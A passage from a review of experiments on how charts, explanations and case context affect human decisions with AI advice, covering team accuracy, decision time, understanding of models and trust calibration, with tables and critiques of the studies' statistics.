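Spitzer and colleagues used a *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the charts' effect on team accuracy came through changes in people's ratings of their own suitability, the model's suitability and the difficulty of the case. An *indirect effect* is the change that the charts make to a rating, multiplied by that rating's association with team accuracy. The *direct effect* is the rest of the charts' effect on team accuracy.

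With data charts alone, people rated themselves and the model about four points higher on a 100-point scale and found the cases slightly easier. But people who rated themselves higher tended to have lower team accuracy, probably because they kept cases that the model would have got right. The charts' indirect effect on team accuracy through self-confidence was therefore −0.06 on the log-odds scale. The indirect effects through ratings of the model and of case difficulty were +0.04 each, so the three almost cancel out.

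The paper misses this because it prints the first figure as +0.06. That can't be right, since the interval beside it runs from −0.09 to −0.02. With the sign corrected, the analysis suggests that data charts alone might help so little because they may teach people about incomes but also make them too reluctant to delegate.

People who saw both kinds of chart rated the model seven points higher but themselves hardly any higher, so they largely avoided this drawback. The indirect effects of seeing both were 0.06 through ratings of the model and 0.04 through ratings of difficulty, while the direct effect was 0.27. Most of their gain therefore did not come through any of the three ratings.

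The analysis can't show that the ratings caused anything, because the researchers randomly assigned the charts but not the ratings. Participants also rated difficulty only after deciding whether to delegate and then classifying the case, so that rating may partly reflect how the classification went.

*Cognitive load*, the mental effort a task demands, rose with the amount of information, according to six questions participants answered at the end. Load was reliably higher with both kinds of chart than with none (p = 0.0006), and the result for model charts alone was borderline (p = 0.0504). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that information about the model is harder to process than information about the data, but load in those two groups differed by only 0.125 points, which was not reliable. The group with both kinds of chart was the most accurate despite the extra effort.

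### Adding information one step at a time

In *Why not both?* (2023), Papantonis and Belle gave each group everything the previous group had, plus something new. The 2025 journal version reports the same experiment. Its abstract gives 120 participants, but its methods section gives 112, and the detailed results fit four groups of 28.

Participants judged whether people in the 1994 census data earned more than the equivalent of $100,000 today. The model was a set of decision trees, and the researchers chose cases on which it was right 75% of the time, about as often as the participants were. Everyone used the two-step workflow for 12 practice trials with outcome feedback and then 16 main trials without it.

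1. The first group saw only the model's prediction.
2. The second also saw the probability the model gave to that prediction.
3. The third also saw the model's *recall* for each income class, meaning the share of people in that class whom the model classifies correctly.
4. The fourth also saw explanations: charts of how much each attribute mattered to this prediction and to the model's predictions in general.

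| Group | First answers right | Final answers right | Gain, with 95% interval (points) | Switch rate | Switches that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 70.5% | 77.9% | 7.4 (2.5 to 11.8) | 50% | 70% |
| + probability | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.5 (0.4 to 7.8) | 37% | 67% |
| + recall | 77.6% | 79.9% | 2.2 (−1.1 to 5.4) | 45% | 58% |
| + explanations | 76.7% | 78.3% | 1.6 (−1.3 to 4.7) | 34% | 59% |

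Final accuracy differed by only two points across the groups. Groups shown more information gained less from the model's advice mainly because their first answers were better, which left less room for improvement. Their smaller gains therefore don't necessarily mean that the extra information made the advice less useful. Participants gave their first answers before seeing any advice on the case, so the difference in those answers must come from chance or from what they had learned on earlier trials. If the richer displays taught people more during practice, the gain column leaves out part of their benefit.

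Final accuracy differed by only 0.6 points between the group that saw only predictions and the group shown probabilities. The intervals are wide enough that showing the probability could have lowered accuracy by about 4 points or raised it by about 5. Papantonis and Belle nevertheless conclude that showing the probability is enough to improve accuracy, because they compare each group with the model's 75% accuracy instead of comparing the two groups directly. Every group finished significantly above 75% except the one that saw only predictions, which narrowly missed. Its interval started at 74.7%, and the interval for the group shown probabilities started at 75%.

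The advice helped most on cases where people tended to be unsure and the model was confident. On these cases, the largest gain was 22 points, in the group that saw only predictions and so couldn't know when the model was confident. The group that saw probabilities gained 11 points. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on displaying the model's confidence. It could arise because people are more willing to switch when they are unsure, and a confident model is more often right.

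On cases where both tended to be confident, accuracy in the group with explanations fell by 5 points. The authors suggest that the explanations may have caused overreliance, or that participants had too much information to keep track of.

The information had clearer effects on understanding than on accuracy:

- **Reliance.** Participants rated how much they had relied on the model, and the groups did not differ reliably overall (p = 0.14). In the group with probabilities, these ratings were 19% higher when the model was confident than when it was unsure. In the other groups they hardly changed.
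- **Understanding.** The group with explanations rated its understanding higher than the groups with probability or recall, but not reliably higher than the group with predictions alone. It did much better on a final test. For example, 64% of its members could name the attribute that mattered most to one particular prediction, and nobody in the other three groups could. With eight options, guessing would have produced about ten right answers among those 84 people, so they probably shared a mistaken idea of how the model worked.
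- **Trust.** Average ratings did not differ reliably between groups (p = 0.60). Participants trusted confident predictions more than unsure ones in the group with probabilities (by 10%) and in the group with explanations (by 12%), but not reliably in the group with recall.

### Which addition made the difference?

A *cumulative design* like this one estimates what each item adds to everything already on the screen. Comparing the second group with the first gives the effect of showing the probability. Comparing the third with the second gives the effect of adding recall for people who already see the probability. Comparing the fourth with the first gives the effect of all the added items together, but no comparison gives the effect of recall or explanations on their own.

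In a cumulative experiment, the order of the additions can greatly affect how much each one appears to help. Spitzer and colleagues avoided this by testing all four combinations of two kinds of chart, which is called a *factorial design*. If they had added one kind at a time, the model charts would have appeared to add 7.2 − 1.7 = 5.5 points when added after the data charts, but only 2.5 points when added first. Testing every combination of the three additions in *Why not both?* would have taken eight groups instead of four.

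The last step in that experiment also changed several things at once. The fourth group got two kinds of explanation and an introduction to reading them, and the researchers kept only participants who then answered at least two of three questions correctly. The other groups did not take this test. Some of the difference between the fourth group and the others may therefore come from the introduction, or from removing people who found the charts hard to read.

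The recall figures are also easy to misread. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people earn more than $100,000, and the model identifies 100 of them but wrongly adds 20 others. Its recall for high earners is 50%, but its predictions of high income are right 100 times out of 120, or 83% of the time. Someone deciding whether to accept a prediction needs the second figure, called *precision*. Papantonis and Belle themselves describe recall as if it were precision.

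Participants may have read it that way too. On cases where people tended to be unsure and the model was confident, those who saw recall switched to a prediction of "less than $100,000" 89% of the time, but to "more than $100,000" only 41% of the time. The group that saw only the prediction and its probability switched 60% and 57% of the time, respectively. These percentages come from few trials, and the preprint reports no significant differences in switching. If the pattern is real, the recall figures changed people's behaviour, but may have led them to reject high-income predictions that were more reliable than they looked.

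## Does contextual information slow decisions down?

Explanations often slow people down, while facts about the case seem to add little time. In two experiments published in 2025, people took between 1.7 and 4 times as long when the model's answer came with an explanation, with no clear gain in accuracy. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study spent only about 8 seconds (5%) longer on a case when they also had the patient's history. Many of these times are inexact because timers started late or ran while people were doing something else.

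### Reading time and judging time

Context can change decision time in two ways. It gives people more to read, and it makes the judgement easier or harder.

Suppose someone takes 6 seconds to read a loan application and 8 seconds to decide, 14 in total. A chart of similar applicants takes another 3 seconds to read. If the chart confirms the person's first impression, deciding might take only 4 seconds, for a total of 13. If it contradicts that impression, deciding might take 12 seconds, for a total of 21. With equal numbers of both cases, the chart adds an average of 3 seconds, the same as if it added only reading time.

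The effect on judging is easiest to see when the amount of information stays the same. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (*What's the Difference?*, 2026) asked 81 people to diagnose patients from short descriptions. Participants then heard a scripted recommendation of two or three sentences and chose again. They took longer when the recommendation contradicted their first choice than when it agreed, even though the contradicting recommendations were no longer than the agreeing ones.

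In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues timed how long 283 people took to make a final prediction about a student after seeing the model's answer. Compared with no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long when the important facts were highlighted, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written explanation. All three formats covered the same kind of information, so much of the difference between them probably comes from how long each takes to read. People took about half as long to decide when the model agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed.

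The comparison between formats isn't perfect, because the researchers tested the chart and the text in a second round, with new participants and a different model.

### Why time means little without accuracy

People can usually be more accurate if they take longer, which is called the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. A change in decision time may therefore show only that people chose a different balance between speed and care. These invented figures show how accurate people would be at three speeds:

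| Seconds per case | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 66% |
| 12 | 72% | 76% |
| 16 | 75% | 81% |

Suppose people without context take 12 seconds and get 72% right. The result of the experiment then depends on how long people with context choose to take:

- At 16 seconds, they are slower but 9 points more accurate. Three of those points would have come from taking 16 seconds without context.
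- At 12 seconds, they are equally fast and 4 points more accurate.
- At 8 seconds, they are faster but 6 points less accurate.

A researcher who looked only at time could conclude that the same context slows people down, speeds them up or has no effect on their speed. Giving both groups the same amount of time would show the effect of the context itself.

Comparing fast and slow decisions in existing data can't replace such a test. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) found that slower participants judged incomes more accurately, by about one percentage point per extra second. But careless participants may have been fast and inaccurate, in which case making them wait would not have helped. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, by contrast, final answers given in under 2 seconds were right 75% of the time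 and those that took over 20 seconds were right 67% of the time, probably because people spent longer on the cases they found hard.

### Recent experiments with explanations

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of how explanations affect decision time. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone used all five versions of the screen in varying order, judging 20 cases with each. The advice came from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, and was right 80% of the time.

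| What participants saw | Tutors: seconds | Others: seconds | Tutors: accuracy | Others: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.7 | 7.2 | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| AI verdict only | 5.9 | 6.9 | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 10.3 | 11.9 | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| Verdict and highlighted phrases | 11.1 | 12.6 | 70.7% | 76.2% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlights | 11.9 | 12.1 | 72.9% | 76.8% |

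Explanations added 4 to 6 seconds to each decision. Accuracy was slightly higher with them, but not reliably so. People took hardly any longer with both kinds of explanation than with one, which suggests that they didn't study both in full.

People may also skip an explanation, so a small time cost doesn't show that explanations are quick to use. In their second round, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. The model had agreed with everyone's first answer on that case, so participants had little reason to read on.

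### Recent experiments with facts about the case

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested context about the case under time pressure. They showed 35 clinicians videos of simulated emergencies in which a voice described an injured child, and the clinicians decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some videos, a display collected the vital signs and examination findings as the voice reported them. In others, the display also gave recommendations at the end.

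Showing the findings, with or without recommendations, did not significantly change the time to a first answer (p = 0.87) or a final one (p = 0.34). The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the findings and recommendations as with no display. With the findings alone they were 1.26 times as high, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so the findings alone might have raised the odds considerably or lowered them slightly.

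The absence of a delay is weak evidence that contextual information doesn't slow decisions, because the timing depended on the voice. It spoke for 73 to 108 seconds, and the clinicians had only 30 seconds after it finished. They settled on most of their answers while it was still speaking. In a third of the decisions where the display was due to give a recommendation, they had moved on before the recommendation appeared.

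Well-organised information may save time. In *VERA* (2026), ten people answered questions about AI systems using either raw files or a dashboard. The median time per question was 56 seconds with the files and 30 with the dashboard, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.064). With the dashboard, people who already read the files accurately became faster, and those who had got every question wrong became more accurate. One participant's times were not informative because they reflected how quickly that person gave up.

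### Three earlier studies

Alufaisan and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to see no AI prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with a rule explaining it. Each participant judged 50 people, predicting either their income or whether they would commit another crime. Decision times did not differ reliably between the three displays (F(2,294) = 2.13, p = 0.12). Income decisions took 1.6 seconds longer than crime decisions, probably because the income records listed about twice as many facts.

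This experiment could easily have missed a delay of half a second, but probably not one of much more than a second. The F statistic for the 1.6-second difference was 28.52, which implies a standard error of 1.6 / √28.52 = 0.30 seconds. Each display had 100 participants, compared with 150 for each type of record, so the standard error for comparing two displays is about 0.37 seconds. The later results of Chen and colleagues therefore reflect a real difference between tasks or explanations, not just a larger or more sensitive experiment.

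Ford and Keane (2022) studied harder judgements in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*. They showed 96 English speakers a model's classifications of handwritten digits, each explained with three similar images. Half the digits were familiar, and half were in Kannada, an Indian script.

| Digits | Seconds when the model was right | Seconds when it was wrong | Model errors that participants spotted |
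|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 11.5 | 15.4 | 77% |
| Kannada | 13.3 | 15.4 | 43% |

Every page contained the same amount of material, so the extra 2 to 4 seconds people spent on the model's mistakes went into making the judgement rather than reading more. People spent equally long on mistakes in both scripts, although they spotted far fewer in Kannada. The study can't show whether explanations slowed people down, because everyone saw them. The times also include rating how correct the model was and how helpful the explanation was.

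In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) analysed data from 131 people who accepted or rejected wines with the help of a scoring system. A chart showed how much each chemical measurement raised or lowered the score. The researchers compared two ways of handling uncertain measurements.

Showing the uncertainty on the chart raised the average decision time from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds without improving accuracy. Suppressing the uncertainty, by giving uncertain measurements less weight in the score, did not reliably add time, even though people could compare the adjusted chart with the original. More material on screen therefore doesn't always slow decisions. With suppression, people got about 13.9 wines out of 15 right, compared with 12.6 with the ordinary chart.

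Wang and colleagues suggest that greater trust made people more decisive. Suppression also made the final score look less uncertain, which could have made the choice seem easier. The researchers had chosen wines that the system scored accurately, so people risked little by deciding quickly. If the system had been wrong, hiding the uncertainty might have led people to make mistakes quickly.

### How to measure decision time

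Decision times are usually skewed: most are short and a few are very long. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the mean was 13.2 seconds but the median, the middle value, was only 5.9. An invented example shows how much a single long time can matter:

| Display | Five decision times (seconds) | Mean | Median | Average using logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without context | 5, 6, 6, 7, 120 | 28.8 | 6 | 10.9 |
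| With context | 8, 9, 9, 10, 11 | 9.4 | 9 | 9.3 |

The mean decision time is 19 seconds shorter with context, but the median is 3 seconds longer. Averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back reduces the influence of the 120-second decision but doesn't remove it. That time should count if the person was thinking about the decision, but not if they were interrupted.

Taking logarithms of decision times works well when the skew is genuine, because it turns differences into ratios such as "twice as long". Wang and colleagues did this and confirmed their result with tests based on ranks and medians. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues used a Gamma model, which allows for a long tail of slow decisions without transforming the times. Managers planning staff hours still need the mean, because total workload depends on it.

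Converting results back from logarithms also requires care. Spillner and colleagues write that doubling the time spent on the first answer adds 26% to the time spent on the second. With natural logarithms, their coefficient of 0.234 implies an increase of only 18% (2^0.234 ≈ 1.18).

Idle time is a particular problem in online studies, but removing extreme times can bias the results. Chen and colleagues wanted to exclude a few people who had disconnected or done something else, but the statistics for their main comparison of times imply that it included only 58 of the 95 participants. If many of the others were slow readers, explanations could slow decisions more than the comparison indicates. It would be better to record when the page is out of view and to set the exclusion rules before looking at the results.

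*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested three styles of written explanation on 320 people. Decision time differed between the displays (F(3,312) = 3.00, p = 0.03), mainly because people were much slower after extremely persuasive explanations. Accuracy did not differ reliably.

However, the explanations appeared word by word, and the timer started only when they were complete. The average delay was about 0.06 seconds per word, so a 100-word explanation would have taken about 6 seconds to appear. The reported times therefore leave out most of the reading and don't measure how much longer the whole decision took.

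Minimum viewing times, such as the 10 seconds that Spitzer and colleagues required, can hide differences in decision time. If people would otherwise take 6 seconds without context and 9 with it, both times would be recorded as about 10 seconds. A maximum time can also hide differences by cutting off the slowest decisions. Since people get faster with practice, researchers should counterbalance the order of the displays.

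### When are extra seconds worth it?

If context improves accuracy, dividing the extra time per case by the gain in accuracy gives the time spent to prevent one mistake. For the tutors in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, showing both explanations instead of the verdict alone added 6 seconds per case and 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. That is 6 / 0.026 = 231 seconds, or nearly four minutes, per mistake prevented, if the gain was real. Four minutes would be reasonable for avoiding a wrong diagnosis but too long for avoiding a wrong label that someone can correct in ten seconds.

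Extra time is also more useful when people spend it checking the model. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists looked for brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They took longer when they used the AI as a quality check than when it helped them directly, but the paper suggests that better error-checking could justify the extra time, especially while people are learning to use the system. One participant saved time by examining only the events the AI had flagged, so they could not have found any it missed.

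In an emergency, a delay can cause harm, and context that arrives after the decision is useless. In less urgent settings, designers could save time by showing extra context only when the person and the model disagree, since people look at explanations for longer in those cases. But people would then get no help when they and the model make the same mistake. In the diagnosis experiment, people changed their answer only 1.2% of the time after the AI agreed with them.

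## Do people who see context understand the model better?

Context often helps people predict what a model will do, though usually only modestly. The evidence that it helps them notice the model's mistakes is much weaker. In one large set of experiments, people who could see how the model worked corrected a big mistake less often. People's own ratings of their understanding aren't enough to show whether they understand the model, because an easy-to-read display can make them confident about things it doesn't show.

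### Four kinds of understanding

Researchers use "understanding" to mean at least four things, and each needs its own kind of test item. These items are slightly shortened from the experiments below.

| Kind of understanding | Sample item | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that one understands | "I understand the admission algorithm", rated from 1 to 7 | None, since it is a rating |
| Predicting the model's output | Here is an applicant's profile. Which of four decisions will the algorithm make? | The algorithm's actual decision |
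| Spotting an error | The model prices a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet at $1.5 million. What would it sell for? | Well below $1.5 million |
| Knowing what a display leaves out | A chart ranks health measurements by their importance to the model. Would a higher body mass index raise the predicted risk: true, false or cannot infer? | Cannot infer, because the chart doesn't give the direction of the effect |

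A person can do well on one of these and badly on another. Someone who knows that the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom can predict its price for the apartment in the table, but needs to know something about apartments to see that the price is absurd.

### Predicting a classifier from similar cases

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested whether seeing similar cases helps people predict whether an image classifier will label a photograph "baseball" or "not baseball". Each of 149 people saw 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. They labelled each photograph themselves, predicted the classifier's label, rated their confidence in that prediction and then saw the label the classifier had given. In the last two blocks, one group also saw, with each photograph, the four others most similar to it according to the classifier's internal features.

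| Block | Correct predictions out of 20, control group | Correct predictions out of 20, group with similar cases | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nobody sees similar cases) | 12.0 | 12.3 | Not significant |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 | < 0.05 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 | < 0.0001 |

Seeing similar cases helped people predict the classifier's answers, but scores were low. The classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so anyone who always predicted the correct label would have scored 14 without knowing anything about the classifier. Only the group shown similar cases averaged more than that, reaching 14.3 in the last block. The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 0.2 for that average, so the group wasn't reliably better than the simple rule.

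People seem to have used the similar photographs as a rough guide to the classifier's answer. Their predictions tended to improve when most of the four matched that answer and to get worse when few did. Although seeing similar photographs made people better at predicting the classifier, it made them worse at labelling the original photographs themselves. They labelled 98.9% correctly in the first block but only 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, while the control group stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, 56% of the people who saw similar cases chose the right label, compared with 99% of the control group.

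The group with similar cases was also slightly less confident in its predictions, at 4.75 on a seven-point scale against 4.89 for the control group. Glasgow and colleagues left the first block out of this comparison because people were still learning about the classifier and working out how confident to be. That is reasonable, but the first block would also have shown whether the two groups already differed in confidence before similar cases appeared.

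The confidence result is weaker than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The test treats all 5,960 ratings (40 from each of 149 people) as independent, but some people are consistently more confident than others. If these differences between people made up only 10% of the variation in ratings, the standard error would be √(1 + 39 × 0.1) ≈ 2.2 times as large. The t statistic would fall from 3.84 to about 1.7, and the result would no longer be statistically significant.

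### Test scores and self-ratings

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, directly compared people's tested understanding with their own ratings of it. They asked 199 people to learn how an algorithm sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. A control group saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm used. The other four groups used interfaces that differed in two ways. *White-box* versions had a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to a decision, while *black-box* versions showed only the applicant's attributes and the decision. In interactive versions, people could change an applicant's attributes and see the decision update, but in static versions they could only browse fixed profiles.

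Some of the quiz's 12 questions asked about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, which kept people from relying on common sense. Anyone would guess that a higher grade average helps an applicant, so a correct answer about grade average wouldn't show that the person had learned anything about the algorithm.

| Interface | Quiz score out of 12 | Rated understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes | Rated trust (1 to 7) |
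|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static black-box | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static white-box | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive black-box | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive white-box | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Interactivity clearly improved quiz scores, but people took several minutes longer in total to explore the interface and answer the quiz. If people could still use the interactive versions during the quiz, some may have entered an applicant's details and read off the answer.

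Cheng and colleagues report that interactive versions of the interface added about two correct answers and white-box versions about one. But their regression appears to combine the control group with the static black-box group, since its baseline of 4.88 is about halfway between the two groups' scores. Comparing only the four interfaces reduces the gains to 1.6 and 0.7. They also report that all four interfaces beat the control, but the static black-box version did not do so reliably.

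The data are too imprecise to support their best-known conclusion, that white-box explanations improve tested understanding but not rated understanding. Interactivity raised quiz scores by 1.6 correct answers and ratings by about 0.38 points. At that rate, the white-box chart's gain of 0.7 correct answers should raise ratings by about 0.16 points. The actual rise was 0.04, with a standard error of roughly 0.18, so ratings may have risen in step with quiz scores or not at all.

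Differences between people give better evidence that self-rated understanding doesn't always match quiz scores. People who described themselves as more experienced with technology rated their understanding higher but scored no better on the quiz. People with a bachelor's degree scored about one point higher but didn't rate their understanding any higher.

None of the interfaces reliably changed trust. The largest difference from the control group was 0.24 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.8, so a moderate increase is still possible. In their comments, some people were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, however well they understood it. Others distrusted the algorithm because the attribute names were hidden. Hiding the names made the quiz fairer, but it may have lowered trust in every group.

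Some recent studies still rely on people's ratings of their own understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people who saw charts explaining a model rated their understanding and trust higher when a language model added a written explanation. In the loan task of *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people reported understanding the AI's information less well when they also saw *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change to the case that would have changed the decision. Neither result shows whether people could predict the model's decisions better or worse.

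In another recent paper, *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, participants rated their understanding before and after a six-question quiz, and the analysis used the later ratings. By then participants had some idea of how hard the questions were, so their ratings may be better informed than those of people who never took a test.

*Conversational Explanations* (2025) used an unusual test question in which three image classifiers gave identical answers on five images but had different explanations. People had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new images, and only the explanations could help them. However, the researchers had picked images on which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations. A person could therefore succeed by choosing the classifier whose explanations looked most sensible, a strategy that doesn't always work with real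 models.

### What people read into a display

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people know what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people four explanations of simple models that predicted the risk of a disease. For each explanation, participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation could confirm or refute only one of the two.

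| Explanation | Correct about what it contains | Correct that it leaves something out |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Ranking of measurements by importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual: the smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model's full structure | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the 39% and the paper's regression. All three are below the 33% expected from guessing. People often assumed, for example, that the two measurements on the map were the most important, although the map didn't rank them.

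With the importance ranking and the model's full structure, people who misread the explanation were also more confident in their answers than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". Part of that gap may arise because people choose "cannot infer" when they feel unsure.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations are more misleading when they are easier to understand, but their evidence comes mostly from the counterfactual explanation. The model's full structure was the hardest explanation to read, yet people did not recognise its limits reliably better than those of the map or the ranking. Each explanation also had its own statements, so some of the differences may come from the wording.

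People chose "cannot infer" on fewer than two of their eight statements. Taken with the table, this implies that they chose it on about 28% of the statements where it was correct and 19% of those where it was wrong. This pattern suggests that people may also have chosen it when an explanation confused them. If so, a confusing explanation would lower the first column and raise the second, even if nobody understood its limits any better. The evidence that people seldom recognise what is missing is much stronger than the evidence that clear explanations cause the problem.

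*Explanation Navigator* (2026) attributes such misreadings to both what an explanation omits and how people reason, and notes that researchers know little about how the two interact.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, who estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help. The model was either *clear*, with its formula on screen, or a *black box*, and it appeared to use either two or eight facts about each apartment. Its rounded price was the same in every version for all the apartments in the table below. The two-fact formula was:

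price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For each apartment in the first experiment, people guessed the model's price, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the selling price themselves. The figures below come from the version published in 2021. The first three columns cover ten ordinary apartments. The last column covers an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at $1,516,000 (1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000), shown as $1.5 million.

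| Version of the model | Average miss when guessing the model's price | Average distance of own estimate from the model's price | Average miss on the selling price | Average estimate for the odd apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two facts | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Clear, eight facts | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Black box, two facts | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
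| Black box, eight facts | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |

The clear two-fact model was by far the easiest to predict, but people's predictions were still off by $132,000 on average, although doing the arithmetic would have brought them within $50,000. Most people probably estimated by eye. The clear eight-fact model was harder to predict than either black box, so seeing the formula helped only when it was short.

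People who saw the clear two-fact model predicted its prices better than those with the eight-fact black box, but they followed those prices no more closely, and their own estimates were no more accurate. People with a model did much better than those without one, who missed by $331,000 on average, but following the model exactly would have reduced the error further, to about $180,000.

People with a clear model stayed closer to its inflated price for the odd apartment than people with a black box did (p = 0.003). The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. The odd apartment had no real selling price, so calling $1.5 million a mistake relies on the researchers' judgement, which is hard to dispute. Both experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-fact and eight-fact models overpriced by different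 amounts. The distance between people's estimates and the model's price for this apartment did not differ reliably between the clear and black-box versions in either experiment.

### Is information overload the reason?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people with a clear model overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because they had so many numbers in front of them, which they call *information overload*. They also consider *anchoring*, in which people stay close to a number they have already seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's price were still on screen when they gave their own estimates, so those who could predict the model well had anchored themselves to a price that was too high.

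In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and the clear versions did no harm. This fits both accounts, because people had already looked at each apartment and had their own estimates as anchors.

The fourth experiment separated the two explanations. The researchers stopped asking people to guess the model's price and showed half of them a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, when the model overpriced two apartments, people with the clear model again corrected its price less than people with the black-box model did. Anchoring on their own guesses couldn't explain this, since they hadn't made any. With the message, the two groups no longer differed reliably.

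This supports the idea that people with the clear model overlooked something, but it has three gaps.

- The message's effect on the gap between clear and black-box models is convincing for only one apartment. If answers varied about equally in all four groups, the change in the gap has a t of about 2.6 for the apartment of 726 square feet and only 1.3 for an even smaller one.
- The message also told people to take the unusual layout into account. It may have given them permission to disagree with a price that the formula had made look justified, even if they had noticed the bathrooms already. The researchers recorded estimates and confidence, not what people looked at.
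- If the quantity of numbers were the cause, the clear eight-fact model should have done the most harm. In both of the first two experiments, people who saw it corrected the odd apartment more than people who saw the clear two-fact model.

People who saw the eight-fact version were the worst at predicting the model and at pricing ordinary apartments, so too much detail probably makes a model harder to use. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites similar evidence from a 2018 study of 100 people, in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. But overload is only one plausible reason people missed the model's mistakes.

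### Why predicting the model is a poor stand-in for deciding well

Many researchers test explanations by asking people to predict the model's output, which is cheaper than studying real decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this a *proxy task*. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, they tested whether it gives the same results as a decision task.

People saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Each person used two kinds of explanation. One showed four meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 65 other people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and judged the meal themselves.

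| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Chosen as more trustworthy after predicting the AI | 58% | 42% |
| Chosen as more trustworthy after deciding | 35% | 65% |

The proxy task showed no difference in performance between the explanations, but in the decision task people caught far more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals than when they saw ingredient lists (p = 0.01). People who made decisions still trusted the ingredient lists more, so their preferences were misleading too.

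The 15-point difference almost disappears in overall accuracy, because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals. Weighting the two rows gives about 74% for similar meals and 73% for ingredient lists, both slightly below the 75% that people would have scored by accepting every AI answer.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the mismatch to effort. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI from it, but they can make a decision without reading it, so they may skip a demanding explanation and accept the AI's answer. In the proxy task, people did rate the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding.

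A follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as people in the proxy task had. Talking through each decision may have made them study explanations they would otherwise have skipped. If so, asking people to explain their thinking also changes how they use the display.

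## Does context change trust, and does trust match behaviour?

Context can change how much people trust a model, but explanations usually change it less than information about how often the model is right. People's stated trust is only loosely related to how much they follow the model, and neither measure alone shows whether they trust it at the right times.

### Why more trust is not the goal

Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with the model's accuracy. Suppose a person working alone is right about 75% of medical scans. A model is right about 95% of clear scans and 55% of blurred ones, with equal numbers of each. The table below uses invented numbers to show how often the person replaces their own answer with the model's under three different displays.

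| | Model's accuracy | No context | Persuasive context | Calibrating context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer used, clear scans | 95% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Model's answer used, blurred scans | 55% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Final accuracy, all scans | 75% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

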